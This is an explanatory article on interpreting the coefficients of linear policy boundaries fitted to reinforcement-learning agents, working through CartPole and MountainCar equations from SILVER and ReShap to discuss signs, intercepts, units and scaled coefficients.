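# Reading Feature Importance from the Coefficients of a Linear Policy Boundary

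## What is a linear policy boundary, and how is it obtained from a trained agent?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. A linear policy boundary is one of the simplest forms the learned policy can take. It uses a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the situation, and the agent takes one action when the sum is positive and another when it is negative. Researchers and engineers read the weights like regression coefficients. They take the sign of a weight as the direction in which a number pushes the choice, and its size as a measure of how much that number matters. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) give the second interpretation, writing that the weights of their linear models "indicate the importance of each input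 variable". Whether either interpretation holds depends largely on how the weights were obtained.

CartPole, a small simulated task used as a standard test, illustrates the basic terms. A pole is hinged on a cart, and the agent has to keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. At every time step the agent receives the state, which describes the situation using four numbers, called features: the cart's position x, its velocity x′, the angle θ between the pole and the vertical, and the pole's angular velocity θ′. The policy is the rule that assigns an action to every state, and the two possible actions are 0 (push left) and 1 (push right). The agent earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which the pole stays up. Its return is the total reward over one episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. In CartPole the return cannot exceed 500.

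With n features x₁ to xₙ, the weighted sum has the form

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

where w₁ to wₙ are the coefficients and b is a constant. (The letter x does double duty in this literature: in f(x) it stands for the whole list of features, in CartPole for the cart's position alone.) The boundary is the set of states in which f(x) = 0. With two features it is a straight line and with three a plane. With four it is a flat surface that nobody can draw, though the arithmetic stays the same.

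Li, Siddique and Cao (2025), in *From Explainability to Interpretability*, published the following boundary for a CartPole agent:

f₀₁ = −0.5x − 0.687x′ − 1.09θ − θ′ − 0.018

The subscript in f₀₁ refers to the two actions that the boundary separates. The rule is to push left if f₀₁ is greater than zero and right otherwise. Suppose the cart is stationary at x = 0.1, and the pole leans right by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) and is falling further at θ′ = 0.2. The four terms are −0.05, 0, −0.0545 and −0.2, and adding the constant gives about −0.32. This is negative, so the rule is to push right, which moves the cart back under the pole.

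Linear policies are attractive mostly because a person can do this on paper. A modern agent's policy is usually a neural network, whose parameters are hard to interpret. Deproost and colleagues point out that two networks with different parameters can behave much alike, so no single parameter has a meaning of its own. A common remedy is to explain individual decisions by scoring how much each feature contributed in that state. Li and colleagues object that such local explanations may build trust but do not let a user reproduce or predict what the agent will do in other states. A linear equation gives an answer for every state, though this includes states the agent never reaches, where nobody may have checked it. The project page *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values* describes such equations as "enabling human validation". According to *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto,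 Bonetti and Restelli, 2025), a neural policy hides the relative importance of the features, among other things, and a linear policy promises to show it.

### Built-in and fitted coefficients

An engineer can obtain such an equation in two ways. The first is to restrict the agent to linear policies from the start, so that training only searches for good values of the coefficients and the constant. The agent then computes f at each step and acts on the result, so changing a coefficient changes the rule by which the agent acts. Li and colleagues call methods that search for a readable policy in this way "direct", and note that they usually need expert knowledge to get started and often suit only small problems.

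The indirect route starts with a neural network that has already learned the task. A researcher then fits a simpler model, called the surrogate, to imitate the network. A linear surrogate has coefficients that look just like those of a policy that was linear from the start, but they are estimates fitted to the network's behavior. The network computes its choices differently, and nothing inside it has to correspond to the coefficient of θ.

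The estimated coefficients depend on how the linear surrogate is fitted to the agent. Dispoto and colleagues give an example from financial trading, where prices hardly move most of the time and the choice between buying and holding makes little difference to profit, but matters a great deal during an occasional large move. A linear surrogate has limited flexibility, and if it is fitted only to copy the agent's actions, it gives all these moments equal weight. Their method adds a term based on the advantage of an action, which is how much more return the action is expected to bring than the policy's average behaviour in that state. This gives more weight to moments when a wrong action would greatly reduce the return. Although both surrogates imitate the same agent, there is no reason to expect their coefficients to match. Dispoto and colleagues look for the linear policy that most closely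 resembles the expert, with special weight on matching its performance, rather than the best linear policy for the task.

Deproost and colleagues make another choice. They divide the set of states into regions and fit a separate linear model in each, adding a region wherever the imitation error grows too large. A feature then has as many coefficients as there are regions, and a question about "the" weight of the cart's velocity would have no single answer. (Their models output the strength of a continuous action directly, so strictly they are linear policies without a boundary between two actions.)

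The two cases can overlap. If somebody switches the network off and lets the surrogate drive the cart, the surrogate is a linear policy by construction, and its coefficients are the mechanism of that new controller. They are still only estimates about the network. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It calls an explanation "behaviorally aligned" when the policy is readable by design and so serves as its own explanation, and "behaviorally consistent" when the explanation is built to follow a separate policy, takes its action labels from that policy, and is checked against it by experiment. The paper applies the second label to its own method, also called ReShap. It calls SILVER, the method behind the CartPole equation above, "potentially misaligned" because SILVER infers the actions from a grouping of the states instead of taking them from the policy. Nevertheless,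 the published boundaries from SILVER and its two successors are all fitted to neural networks, so their coefficients are estimates.

### SILVER, step by step

Li and colleagues obtained their equation with a procedure called SILVER (Shapley value-based Interpretable policy Via Explanation Regression). They first trained three CartPole agents, one each with DQN, PPO and A2C, which are standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms. DQN learns to estimate the return from each action, while PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. The researchers then recorded states from 100 runs of each agent.

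The first step replaces every recorded state with a list of Shapley values. Lloyd Shapley devised these in 1953 to divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the output of the policy. One imagines revealing the features one at a time and notes how much the output shifts when feature i appears; the Shapley value of i is the average of that shift over all possible orders. In symbols,

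φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of features that leaves out i, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the output one would expect knowing only the features in C. For CartPole there are 24 orders and, for each feature, eight such sets. The empty set and the full set of the three other features have weight 1/4 each, and the six sets in between have weight 1/12 each.

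A trained policy needs a full state as input, so it has no output when only the features in C are known. Li and colleagues therefore define v(C) as the average of the policy's output over the states that the agent visits and that match the known features. With the actions coded 0 and 1, the value of v for θ alone is the share of visited states with that angle in which the agent pushes right. This definition preserves the correlations among the features because it never combines values that do not occur together.

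The four Shapley values of a state form its Shapley vector. Their sum equals the policy's action in that state minus its average action over all states. In a task with two actions, the sum can therefore take only two values, one for each action. Li and colleagues use this to argue that a flat surface separates the Shapley vectors of the two actions. For an agent that pushes right half of the time, the sums are −0.5 and 0.5, and the natural dividing surface is where the sum is zero. (Their printed formula would put it at 1, outside the two groups. This looks like a sign error, and the algorithm doesn't use the formula.) The argument applies only to Shapley vectors, so the boundary may not be flat in terms of the original positions and angles.

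Li and colleagues then group the vectors using k-means clustering, which places k centres among them to minimise the total squared distance from each vector to its nearest centre. They set k to the number of actions, two for CartPole, and treat each group as the region of one action. They then look for boundary points, vectors about equally far from both centres, which they take to be where the policy is undecided. The condition printed in the paper minimises the difference between the two squared distances, but it should minimise the absolute difference. Without the absolute value, the search would select the vector furthest to one side.

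There is no general way to invert the Shapley formula and recover a state from its Shapley vector. Li and colleagues therefore store each state with its vector in a lookup table, so that they can find the state that belongs to any boundary point.

The last step is to fit a linear regression to these boundary states. Li and colleagues say that other kinds of regression would also work, and that they chose linear regression because it is simple and readable. The fitted boundary is therefore linear by assumption, whatever the shape of the network's own boundary.

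Two details of this step remain unclear. First, the algorithm as printed yields one boundary point for each pair of actions, so only one for CartPole, but fitting three free coefficients and a constant takes at least four. The figures show several points, so the actual computation presumably kept more. Second, Li and colleagues don't say which quantity they regressed on which. The coefficient of θ′ is exactly −1 in all three CartPole boundaries. The coefficient of the car's velocity is also exactly −1 in all three boundaries for MountainCar, their other task, in which a car has to rock its way out of a valley. Predicting that one feature from the others and moving everything to one side of the equation would give this result. If they did this, the −1 reflects how they set up the regression and isn't a finding about the agent.

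Li and colleagues tested the equations by letting each one control the cart for 10 episodes. All three CartPole surrogates reached the maximum return of 500.

### From boundary points to visited states

SILVER infers the action on each side of a boundary from the geometry of the groups. But the groups k-means finds need not match actions, and the assumption that they do becomes less plausible as the number of actions grows. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, October 2025) extends SILVER to address this problem, and Qian and Zhao (2026) describe the full procedure under the same title. The test cases are two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18. In such games a state can lie close to several groups at once, so its position among them no longer determines which action it represents.

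To fix this, Qian and Zhao keep the Shapley vectors, the clustering and the boundary points (the algorithm in their appendix includes the missing absolute value), but they look up the state behind each boundary point, feed it to the trained policy and record the resulting action. They then fit three kinds of surrogate to the resulting small table of states and actions: a linear regression, a logistic regression that computes a separate score for each action, and a decision tree that reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no comparisons.

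The table is small, with one boundary point for each pair of actions, which makes 36 points for MsPacman and 153 for RoadRunner. The features in these games are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen, so a linear regression has to estimate 17 quantities, and for MsPacman it has only 36 examples. All the points come from places where the method assumes the agent is undecided.

ReShap drops the selection of states. Qian and colleagues run the trained agent for 1,000 episodes per game (200 per agent in CartPole), record every state it visits with the action it takes, and fit the surrogate to all of these pairs. They still compute Shapley values to describe how each feature contributes to the agent's decisions, but omitting this step would not change the coefficients. In this respect ReShap is closer to ordinary imitation learning, as in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement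 Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025), where a simpler policy learns from states paired with the expert network's actions.

This record provides far more data. For the A2C agent in MsPacman, it holds 173,506 states, but the agent took action 8 in every one, so the linear surrogate is the constant 8.00 and contains no features. A surrogate fitted to visited states can reflect only what the agent did in those states, and if the action never varies, there is no relationship between features and actions to fit.

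The meaning of f also differs between SILVER and ReShap. SILVER compares the output with zero. In ReShap, the linear regression predicts the action's number, and Qian and colleagues round the prediction to the nearest valid number. They print their CartPole equations without a decision rule, but if the same rounding applies, the agent's choice switches at f = 0.5, and subtracting 0.5 from the constant puts the equation in the form f = 0.

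Both Atari papers also tested whether people can work out a surrogate's action themselves, with 30 participants in Qian and Zhao and 50 in the ReShap study. Participants in both studies used a decision tree. People could plausibly do the same with a linear equation in 16 features, since it takes only multiplication and addition, but neither experiment tested this.

### Fidelity

Fidelity, the usual measure of how well a surrogate imitates its agent, is the fraction of compared states in which the two choose the same action. It does not measure how well the surrogate plays. At 97 per cent fidelity, the surrogate and agent disagree in 15 of 500 states.

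The figure depends on which states one compares. A surrogate controlling the cart makes its own mistakes, which can lead it into states that the agent would never have entered and that were absent from the data used for the fit. Dispoto and colleagues describe older methods, DAGGER and VIPER, that address this by letting the imitator act and querying the expert for its action in each state the imitator reaches. The expert must therefore be available throughout, whereas fitting to a fixed record requires it only once.

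Return does not measure how often a surrogate chooses the same action as the network it came from. The three CartPole surrogates each scored 500 points, which shows that each equation can balance the pole, but many different policies can keep a pole upright for 500 steps.

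## What does the sign of a coefficient say about the choice of action?

If one feature xᵢ rises by δ and the other features stay fixed, f changes by wᵢδ. Raising a feature therefore moves f up, towards the action that the rule assigns to positive f, if its coefficient is positive, and down, towards the other action, if its coefficient is negative.

In SILVER's equation for the DQN agent, f is about −0.32 at the state worked out earlier (x = 0.1, x′ = 0, θ = 0.05 and θ′ = 0.2), so the rule is to push right. The coefficient of θ′ is −1, so raising θ′ to 0.3 lowers f to about −0.42, and the push is still to the right. Lowering θ′ raises f, and the choice switches to left once θ′ falls below about −0.12. Because the rule is linear, raising θ′ with the other three features fixed can switch the choice from left to right but never back. A neural network has no such restriction, so a linear surrogate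 can give a single sign to a feature whose effect in the network changes direction from state to state.

"Held fixed" refers to a comparison of two states, not to a change over time. No push in CartPole changes the cart's velocity without also affecting the pole. The recorded states may also contain few pairs that differ in only one feature. When features vary together, a feature's coefficient can have the opposite sign to the one it would have if it were fitted alone.

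### Recoding a feature or an action

Measuring the pole's angle in degrees instead of radians divides its coefficient by about 57.3, so −1.09 becomes −0.019. The product of the coefficient and the angle stays the same, so the boundary does too. The coefficient stays negative because the conversion factor is positive. Measuring the cart's position leftwards from the centre, however, multiplies its coefficient by −1, changing it from −0.5 to +0.5, although the controller pushes the cart as before.

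Recoding the actions reverses every sign at once. In SILVER a positive f means left, while in ReShap a higher f means right, so the published CartPole equations have opposite signs throughout:

| Method and agent | Higher f favours | x | x′ | θ | θ′ | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILVER, DQN | left | −0.5 | −0.687 | −1.09 | −1 | −0.018 |
| SILVER, PPO | left | −0.193 | −0.523 | −1 | −1 | 0.0014 |
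| SILVER, A2C | left | −0.4875 | −0.9811 | −1.09 | −1 | 0 |
| ReShap, DQN | right | 1.48 | 1.26 | 3.97 | 2.62 | 0.594 |
| ReShap, PPO | right | 0.892 | 5.57 | 38.7 | 5.94 | 0.508 |
| ReShap, A2C | right | 0.841 | 3.58 | 6.71 | 4.48 | −0.498 |

Once the action coding is taken into account, the two methods agree on the direction of all four features for all three agents. In every row, a higher value of any feature favours pushing right.

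A reader who misses the difference in coding will get the wrong action. Qian and colleagues reprint SILVER's equations next to their own, using the letter f in both but leaving out SILVER's rule. Applying ReShap's rounding to SILVER's −0.32 gives 0, which means push left, even though the pole is falling to the right.

The same sign can favour opposite actions even within one paper. Li and colleagues explain that a positive Shapley value means the feature favours the action with the higher number, which in CartPole is pushing right. In their boundary equation, a positive coefficient favours pushing left. A Shapley value also applies to a single state, whereas a coefficient describes a change between states.

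### The constant

The constant b, also called the intercept, is the value of f when every feature is zero, and its sign gives the action in that one state. In CartPole, this is the state where the cart is at rest in the middle of the track and the pole is upright and still. The intercept is −0.018 in SILVER's DQN equation, which means push right, and +0.0014 in its PPO equation, which means push left. Both values are close to zero. In the DQN equation, tilting the pole one degree to the left is enough to reverse the action.

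It is tempting to read the constant as the agent's default action, but it depends on where each feature has its zero. MountainCar shows this well. SILVER's equation for the DQN agent in that task is

f₀₁ = 0.013x − x′ + 0.0033

where x is the car's position, x′ is its velocity and positive f again means left. The constant is positive, so a car at rest at x = 0 accelerates left. That position isn't the bottom of the valley, however. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, the documentation of the task in the software library that Li and colleagues used, gives the pull of gravity in each time step as −0.0025 cos(3x). This is zero at x = −π/6, or about −0.52, which is the valley floor, and it is strongest at x = 0, on the slope up to the flag. At rest on the valley floor, f is about −0.0035 and the car accelerates right.

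If we measure position from the valley floor instead, the equation becomes 0.013u − x′ − 0.0035, where u is the new position. The constant changes sign, but both coefficients and the policy stay the same.

If ReShap's rounding also applies in CartPole, one has to subtract 0.5 from the CartPole constants before reading their signs. The DQN and PPO constants then become 0.094 and 0.008, both close to zero, and the A2C constant becomes −0.998. With the cart at rest and the pole upright, the A2C equation switches from left to right at x = 1.19, about halfway to the right-hand limit of the track. Measuring position from that point would remove the constant. The switch point could mean that the agent keeps the cart well to the right of centre or that the constant was printed with the wrong sign, and the equation alone isn't enough to tell which. A constant of +0.498 would put the switch at x =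 0.002, almost exactly in the middle of the track.

### Why the cart first moves away from the centre

In all six CartPole equations, the sign of the position coefficient makes a push to the right more likely the further right the cart is. For example, with the cart at rest at x = 1 and the pole upright, SILVER's DQN equation gives f = −0.518, so the rule is to push right, towards the edge. This looks wrong at first. According to Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, an episode ends when the cart goes more than 2.4 units from the centre, so one would expect a sensible controller to push a cart that is too far right back to the left.

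The explanation lies in how the cart moves the pole. Lundberg (2002), in *The Inverted Pendulum System*, gives the pole's angular acceleration as

θ″ = (g/l) sin θ − (x″/l) cos θ

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the pendulum and x″ is the acceleration of the cart. The first term makes a leaning pole fall further. The second has a minus sign, so accelerating the cart to the right tips the pole to the left. The cart then has to move left to get back under the pole, and this takes it towards the centre.

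The same boundary produces both movements. Suppose that after a few pushes to the right the cart is at x = 1.02 with velocity 0.8, and the pole leans left at θ = −0.04 and is falling at θ′ = −1.2. The terms are −0.51 for position, −0.55 for the cart's velocity, 0.04 for the angle and 1.2 for the pole's angular velocity. Adding the constant gives an f of about 0.17, so the policy now pushes left. The position term still counts towards pushing right, but the term for the pole's angular velocity outweighs it.

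Lundberg compares this to balancing a ruler on one's hand. To move the ruler right, one first moves the hand sharply left so that the ruler leans right, and then catches it. He credits the electrical engineer William Siebert with observing that this kind of feedback initially increases the deviation in position, which is the desired effect. In Lundberg's analysis, the cart drifts without this feedback and soon runs out of track.

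Lundberg and Roberge (2003), in *Classical Dual-Inverted-Pendulum Control*, describe the position term as an offset, proportional to the cart's position, added to the measured angle. SILVER's equation has the same form, since −0.5x − 1.09θ equals −1.09(θ + 0.46x). At x = 0.1, the controller therefore acts as if the pole leaned 2.6 degrees further right than it does. It corrects for this imaginary lean, which leaves the real pole leaning towards the centre.

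The equation of motion also shows that the sign is hardly a matter of choice. Suppose a controller sets the cart's acceleration to k₁x + k₂x′ + k₃θ + k₄θ′, with positive values to the right. For small angles, the cart and pole then move in combinations of terms that grow or shrink as eˢᵗ, where t is time and s solves

ls⁴ + (k₄ − lk₂)s³ + (k₃ − lk₁ − g)s² + gk₂s + gk₁ = 0

A disturbance dies away only if every solution s has a negative real part, which requires all the coefficients of the polynomial to be positive. The last two terms give k₁ > 0 and k₂ > 0, and the second and third then require k₄ and k₃ to be positive too. So a controller of this form with a negative k₁, which pushes the cart straight back towards the centre, cannot settle the system. CartPole's pushes have a fixed strength, so the result doesn't apply exactly, but it makes the agreement between SILVER and ReShap less impressive.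 If nearly any linear rule that keeps the pole up and the cart on the track needs these signs, finding them reveals little about a particular network.

The sign therefore shows the direction of the immediate push, but not its purpose. Someone who read the position coefficient as a goal would conclude that the agent's goal is to leave the track. The goal doesn't determine the sign either. Lundberg and Roberge simulated a cart that carries two pendulums of different lengths and starts ten centimetres to the right of the centre. To bring it back, their controller moves it slightly left, then right, then left again. The short pendulum has to lean right before both can lean left. With one pendulum, the cart first moves right to reach the same goal.

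### When a sign never changes the action

SILVER's three MountainCar equations all have a negative velocity coefficient, so moving faster to the right favours accelerating right, and moving faster to the left favours accelerating left. This is also sound, because the car cannot drive straight up to the flag. The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per time step, while gravity on the steepest part of the slope changes it by 0.0025. Accelerating in the direction of motion adds energy to each swing, including the swings away from the flag, until the car can climb the right-hand slope.

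For the DQN agent, the printed equation matches this rule fairly closely. The choice of action switches at a velocity of x′ = 0.013x + 0.0033, which stays between about −0.012 and 0.011 as the position x ranges from −1.2 to 0.6. Velocity ranges from −0.07 to 0.07, so every position has possible velocities on both sides of the switch.

The other two equations have the same velocity sign, but their constants change the result entirely:

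PPO: f₀₁ = 0.35x − x′ − 0.3

A2C: f₀₁ = 0.003x − x′ − 0.12

The value of f is highest at the largest position and the most negative velocity, x = 0.6 and x′ = −0.07, where it is −0.02 for PPO and −0.048 for A2C. Since f is therefore negative throughout the ranges that Gymnasium gives, the car accelerates right in every state. The velocity coefficient is negative, as before, so raising the velocity lowers f, but no change in velocity changes the action.

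These two equations are probably not the ones Li and colleagues ran. In the standard task, the car starts at rest near the valley floor. If it only accelerates right, it stalls on the slope below the flag and receives a reward of −1 in each of the 200 time steps, the lowest possible return. A policy with that return could not do better than the original networks, as Li and colleagues report the PPO and A2C surrogates did. They may have used differently scaled features or a modified task (they describe two actions, while the standard version has three, including no acceleration), or the printed coefficients may be wrong.

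A feature can also matter in some states and be powerless in others. For a feature with a non-zero coefficient, the choice switches at

xᵢ = −(b + the sum of the other terms) / wᵢ

and the feature can change the action only if this value lies within the range it can take. In SILVER's PPO equation for CartPole, the position term ranges from −0.46 to 0.46 over the length of the track. If the cart is at rest and the pole is upright but falling right at θ′ = 0.3, the choice switches at x = −1.55, and a cart further left than that gets a push to the left. If the pole is falling at θ′ = 0.6, the switch is at x = −3.1, which is off the track, and the push is to the right wherever the cart stands.

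## When can the sizes of two coefficients in one boundary be compared?

A coefficient is the change in f per unit of its feature, so its size depends on the unit. Converting the cart's position in CartPole from metres to centimetres divides its coefficient in SILVER's DQN equation by 100, from −0.5 to −0.005. The policy's decisions stay the same, as they do when radians are changed to degrees. But the coefficient of the pole's angle θ, −1.09, goes from about twice the size of the position coefficient to 218 times its size. If size measured importance, switching to centimetres would make the angle a hundred times more important relative to the position.

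In general, multiplying a feature by c divides its coefficient by c. Refitting an ordinary linear regression to the rescaled data also divides the coefficient by c, but a fit that penalises large coefficients generally does not.

The ratio of two coefficients is an exact rate of exchange between their features. In the DQN equation, 1.09/0.5 is 2.18, so one more radian of lean changes f as much as moving the cart 2.18 metres, and one more degree changes it as much as moving the cart 3.8 centimetres. This rate is the same in every state, and a change of units only restates it. But it doesn't show which feature matters more, because a radian and a metre are not comparable amounts in this task. According to Gymnasium's documentation, an episode ends when the cart passes the 2.4-unit limit or the pole leans more than 0.2095 radians (12 degrees). A radian is nearly five times that angle, while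 2.18 metres is within the position limit.

Even when two features share a unit, comparing their importance requires knowing how much each one varies. If both are distances, their coefficients can be compared metre for metre, but one distance may vary by kilometres and the other by millimetres.

### Scaled coefficients

The usual remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the typical spread of its feature:

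scaled coefficient of xᵢ = wᵢ × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is usually the standard deviation of xᵢ, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The scaled coefficient wᵢsᵢ is the change in f when xᵢ rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay fixed. Converting xᵢ from metres to centimetres divides wᵢ by 100 and multiplies sᵢ by 100, so the product stays the same.

Many analysts standardise the features before fitting instead. They replace each xᵢ with zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ)/sᵢ, where mᵢ is the mean. Substituting this into the original equation gives

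f = w₁s₁z₁ + … + wₙsₙzₙ + (b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ)

so the new coefficients are the scaled coefficients, and the means go into the constant. Someone who has the printed equation and the standard deviations can therefore calculate the scaled coefficients without refitting anything.

Li and colleagues print their equations without the standard deviations of the recorded states. For position and angle, the limits of the task can serve as a rough substitute. In the DQN equation, the position term has size 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 at x = 2.4, and the angle term has size 1.09 × 0.2095 = 0.23 at θ = 0.2095. (These products and the other scaled figures for CartPole and MountainCar below are calculated from the printed coefficients and do not appear in the paper.) The angle's raw coefficient is about twice as large, but position can change f about five times as much before the episode ends.

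This difference affects decisions. In the state worked out earlier (x = 0.1, x′ = 0, θ = 0.05, θ′ = 0.2), f is −0.32, so the policy pushes right. Changing only the position switches the action to left once x falls below −0.545, which is well within the track. Changing only the angle would require a lean of −0.246 radians, about 14 degrees to the left, but the episode ends at 12 degrees. Position can therefore reverse the action in this state and angle can't, even though angle has the larger coefficient.

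The correction doesn't always reverse the order. In ReShap's PPO equation for the same task, the angle's coefficient is 38.7 and the position's is 0.892, a ratio of 43 to 1. At the limits, the two terms are 8.1 and 2.1, so the angle term is still larger, but only by a factor of about four.

### Which scale to use

The limits of an episode are one possible scale, but they may be far from the states where the agent spends its time. A good CartPole agent may never let the pole lean close to 12 degrees. The cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity have no such limits in Gymnasium, so this scale is unavailable for half of the features. The range observed in a record of states is another option, but a single extreme state can determine it, and a longer record can only widen it. A standard deviation uses all the recorded states and becomes more stable as the record grows.

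Another option is to choose fixed steps that are meaningful in the task, such as ten centimetres for the cart and one degree for the pole. The choice is debatable, but every reader can see it. For the two velocities, a natural step is the change from a single push. With the masses, force and time step in Gymnasium's implementation, one push to the right, starting from rest with the pole upright, raises the cart's velocity by about 0.20 and lowers the pole's angular velocity by about 0.29. In the DQN equation, where the raw coefficients are −0.687 and −1, these steps change f by −0.13 and +0.29. The pole's angular velocity therefore has about 2.2 times the effect of the cart's velocity, compared with a ratio of about 1.5 between the raw coefficients.

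The choice of scale can decide the ranking. The following table compares position and angle in SILVER's DQN equation:

| Scale | Step in x | Step in θ (radians) | Change in f from x | Change in f from θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of each | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.09 |
| Standard deviation of the starting states | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Ten centimetres and one degree | 0.1 | 0.0175 | 0.050 | 0.019 |
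| Limits of the episode | 2.4 | 0.2095 | 1.20 | 0.23 |

The row for the starting states uses Gymnasium's rule that all four features start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. Because the features have the same spread at the start, their raw coefficients can be compared directly. Later in the episode, the cart's position can vary much more than the pole's angle, and the ranking may reverse.

Ranking two features often doesn't require exact standard deviations. Position has the larger scaled coefficient whenever its standard deviation (in metres) is more than 2.18 times that of the angle (in radians). If the angle's standard deviation were 0.03 radians, for example, position would rank higher once its own exceeded about 6.5 centimetres, which is less than three per cent of the distance from the centre to the end of the track. A trained agent probably lets the cart drift further than that,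 but the printed equation doesn't show whether it does.

### Comparing a number with a yes-or-no feature

Some features have only two values, which makes a standard deviation harder to interpret. LunarLander, one of the tasks in the ReShap study, has two of them. The agent fires engines to land a craft softly between two flags, and its eight features include a flag for each landing leg that is 1 when the leg touches the ground and 0 otherwise. Qian and colleagues give this linear surrogate for the PPO agent:

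f = 1.81 − 0.0252x − 0.575y − 0.676vₓ − 2.69v_y + 1.12θ + 4.57ω − 0.536c_L − 1.12c_R

where x and y are the position, vₓ and v_y the velocities, θ the craft's angle, ω its angular velocity, and c_L and c_R the flags for the left and right legs. (The task has four actions, and predicting their numbers with one equation causes problems of its own, but units work the same way.)

The angle and the right leg have coefficients of the same size, 1.12. The leg's coefficient is the effect of going from no contact to contact, its only possible change, while the angle's is the effect of tilting the craft by a full radian, or 57 degrees.

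To make the coefficients of numerical and yes-or-no features comparable, Gelman (2008), in *Scaling Regression Inputs by Dividing by Two Standard Deviations*, proposed dividing numerical features by two standard deviations and leaving yes-or-no features as they are. A yes-or-no feature that is 1 half of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a change from 0 to 1 is a change of two standard deviations. The scaled coefficient of a numerical feature then measures a change of the same size, from one standard deviation below its mean to one above it. If the craft's angle had a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, its scaled coefficient would be 0.22, about a fifth of the coefficient for the right leg. Dividing by one standard deviation would give 0.11 and make the angle look half as important relative to the leg. Comparisons among numerical features are the same either way, because dividing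 by two standard deviations instead of one doubles all their scaled coefficients.

The argument is weaker for a flag that is rarely 1. A feature that is 1 in a share p of the states has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). If the right leg touches the ground in only a tenth of the recorded states, the standard deviation is 0.3. Scaling the flag like any other feature then gives a coefficient of 0.34, while Gelman's convention leaves it at 1.12. When the leg touches down, f moves by 1.12, but this seldom happens, so 0.34 is the better guide to how much the flag contributes to the variation of f over a whole flight.

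### The spread belongs to the states

The epidemiologists Greenland, Schlesselman and Criqui raised an older and more general objection to using standard deviations in *The Fallacy of Employing Standardized Regression Coefficients and Correlations as Measures of Effect* (1986). They argued that a standardised coefficient mixes a factor's effect with its spread in the people studied. If an exposure has the same effect per unit in two populations but varies more in one, the standardised coefficients differ, and a reader who sees only those would think that the effects differ.

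The same can happen with a policy. Suppose two laboratories run SILVER's DQN equation as a controller, one on a quiet bench and one where people keep knocking the cart. On the quiet bench, the standard deviations are 0.05 for the position and 0.03 for the angle, so the scaled coefficients have sizes 0.025 and 0.033, and the angle ranks first. In the other laboratory, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05, so the sizes are 0.25 and 0.055, and the position ranks first. Both carts follow the same rule, so the scaled coefficient can't measure how much a feature matters if that is supposed to be a property of the rule alone.

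But it is doubtful that anything could. Taken alone, the rule contains only the rates of exchange between features, and ranking them requires some idea of how much each one changes. The scaled coefficient gets this from the data. In epidemiology, the spread in a sample partly reflects whom the researchers happened to recruit, and this is a good reason to distrust it. With an agent, the recorded states are those the agent itself reached, and anyone with the agent and the simulator can collect more of them. If the question is which features account for the differences among this agent's decisions in this task, the visited states are the right ones to use. (They are the wrong ones for predicting what happens after somebody changes the task, for instance by starting the cart near the edge.)

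Scaling has another problem, with no close parallel in Greenland's setting, because a policy affects the spread of its own inputs. A controller that responds strongly to the pole's angle θ will tend to keep the pole close to upright, which reduces the angle's standard deviation and therefore its scaled coefficient. The angle then looks unimportant partly because the controller handles it so well. Raising the coefficient of θ might even lower the scaled coefficient, if the standard deviation fell by a larger factor than the coefficient rose.

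For this reason, a scaled coefficient is best reported with the raw coefficient, the feature's standard deviation, and the set of states used to compute that standard deviation. Readers can then see whether a small scaled coefficient reflects a weak response or a feature that varied little, and they can recompute it with a different standard deviation.

### MountainCar and the missing units

In SILVER's MountainCar equation for the DQN agent, velocity matters about 6 times as much as position when each is measured over its full range, although its coefficient is 77 times as large in magnitude. Position has a coefficient of 0.013 and a range of 1.8, so its term changes f by 0.023. Velocity has a coefficient of −1 but a range of only 0.14, so its term changes f by 0.14.

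Velocity still ranks above position, and this ranking is fairly safe. Position would rank higher only if its standard deviation were more than 77 times that of velocity, but its range is only 13 times as large.

The coefficients of the PPO equation, 0.35x − x′ − 0.3, don't show whether position or velocity matters more to the agent's choices, because f is negative over the full ranges of both features, as it is in the A2C equation. Velocity has nearly three times the raw coefficient of position, but over the full ranges position changes f by 0.63 and velocity by 0.14, a ratio of 4.5. A scaled coefficient measures how far a feature moves f, which has no bearing on the agent's choices if f never reaches zero.

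Researchers often rescale inputs before training, so rescaled features could explain these two equations, but not every rescaling would. If both features ran from 0 to 1, the A2C equation (0.003x − x′ − 0.12) would be at most 0.003 − 0.12 = −0.117, so the car would still always accelerate right. The PPO equation would be positive only when the car was high on the right-hand slope and moving left at almost full speed.

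Both equations would make sense if the velocity had been multiplied by 100. On the valley floor, the choice would then switch at a velocity of −0.0048 for PPO and −0.0012 for A2C, on either side of the −0.0035 in the DQN equation. Standardised features could also produce a sensible switch near zero velocity. But Li and colleagues describe no rescaling, and the fact that it would fix the equations isn't evidence that anyone did it. A misprint is also possible. The project page *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Shapley Values* prints the PPO equation in the same form, which is slight evidence against an error confined to one table, but one version may be a copy of the other.

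Which feature matters more depends on whether the velocity was multiplied by 100, which the paper neither mentions nor rules out. If it was, its range in the PPO equation would be 14 instead of 0.14. Velocity would then change f by 14 and position by 0.63, so velocity would matter 22 times as much as position. Without the multiplication, the same printed coefficients would make position matter 4.5 times as much as velocity.

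### Features without units

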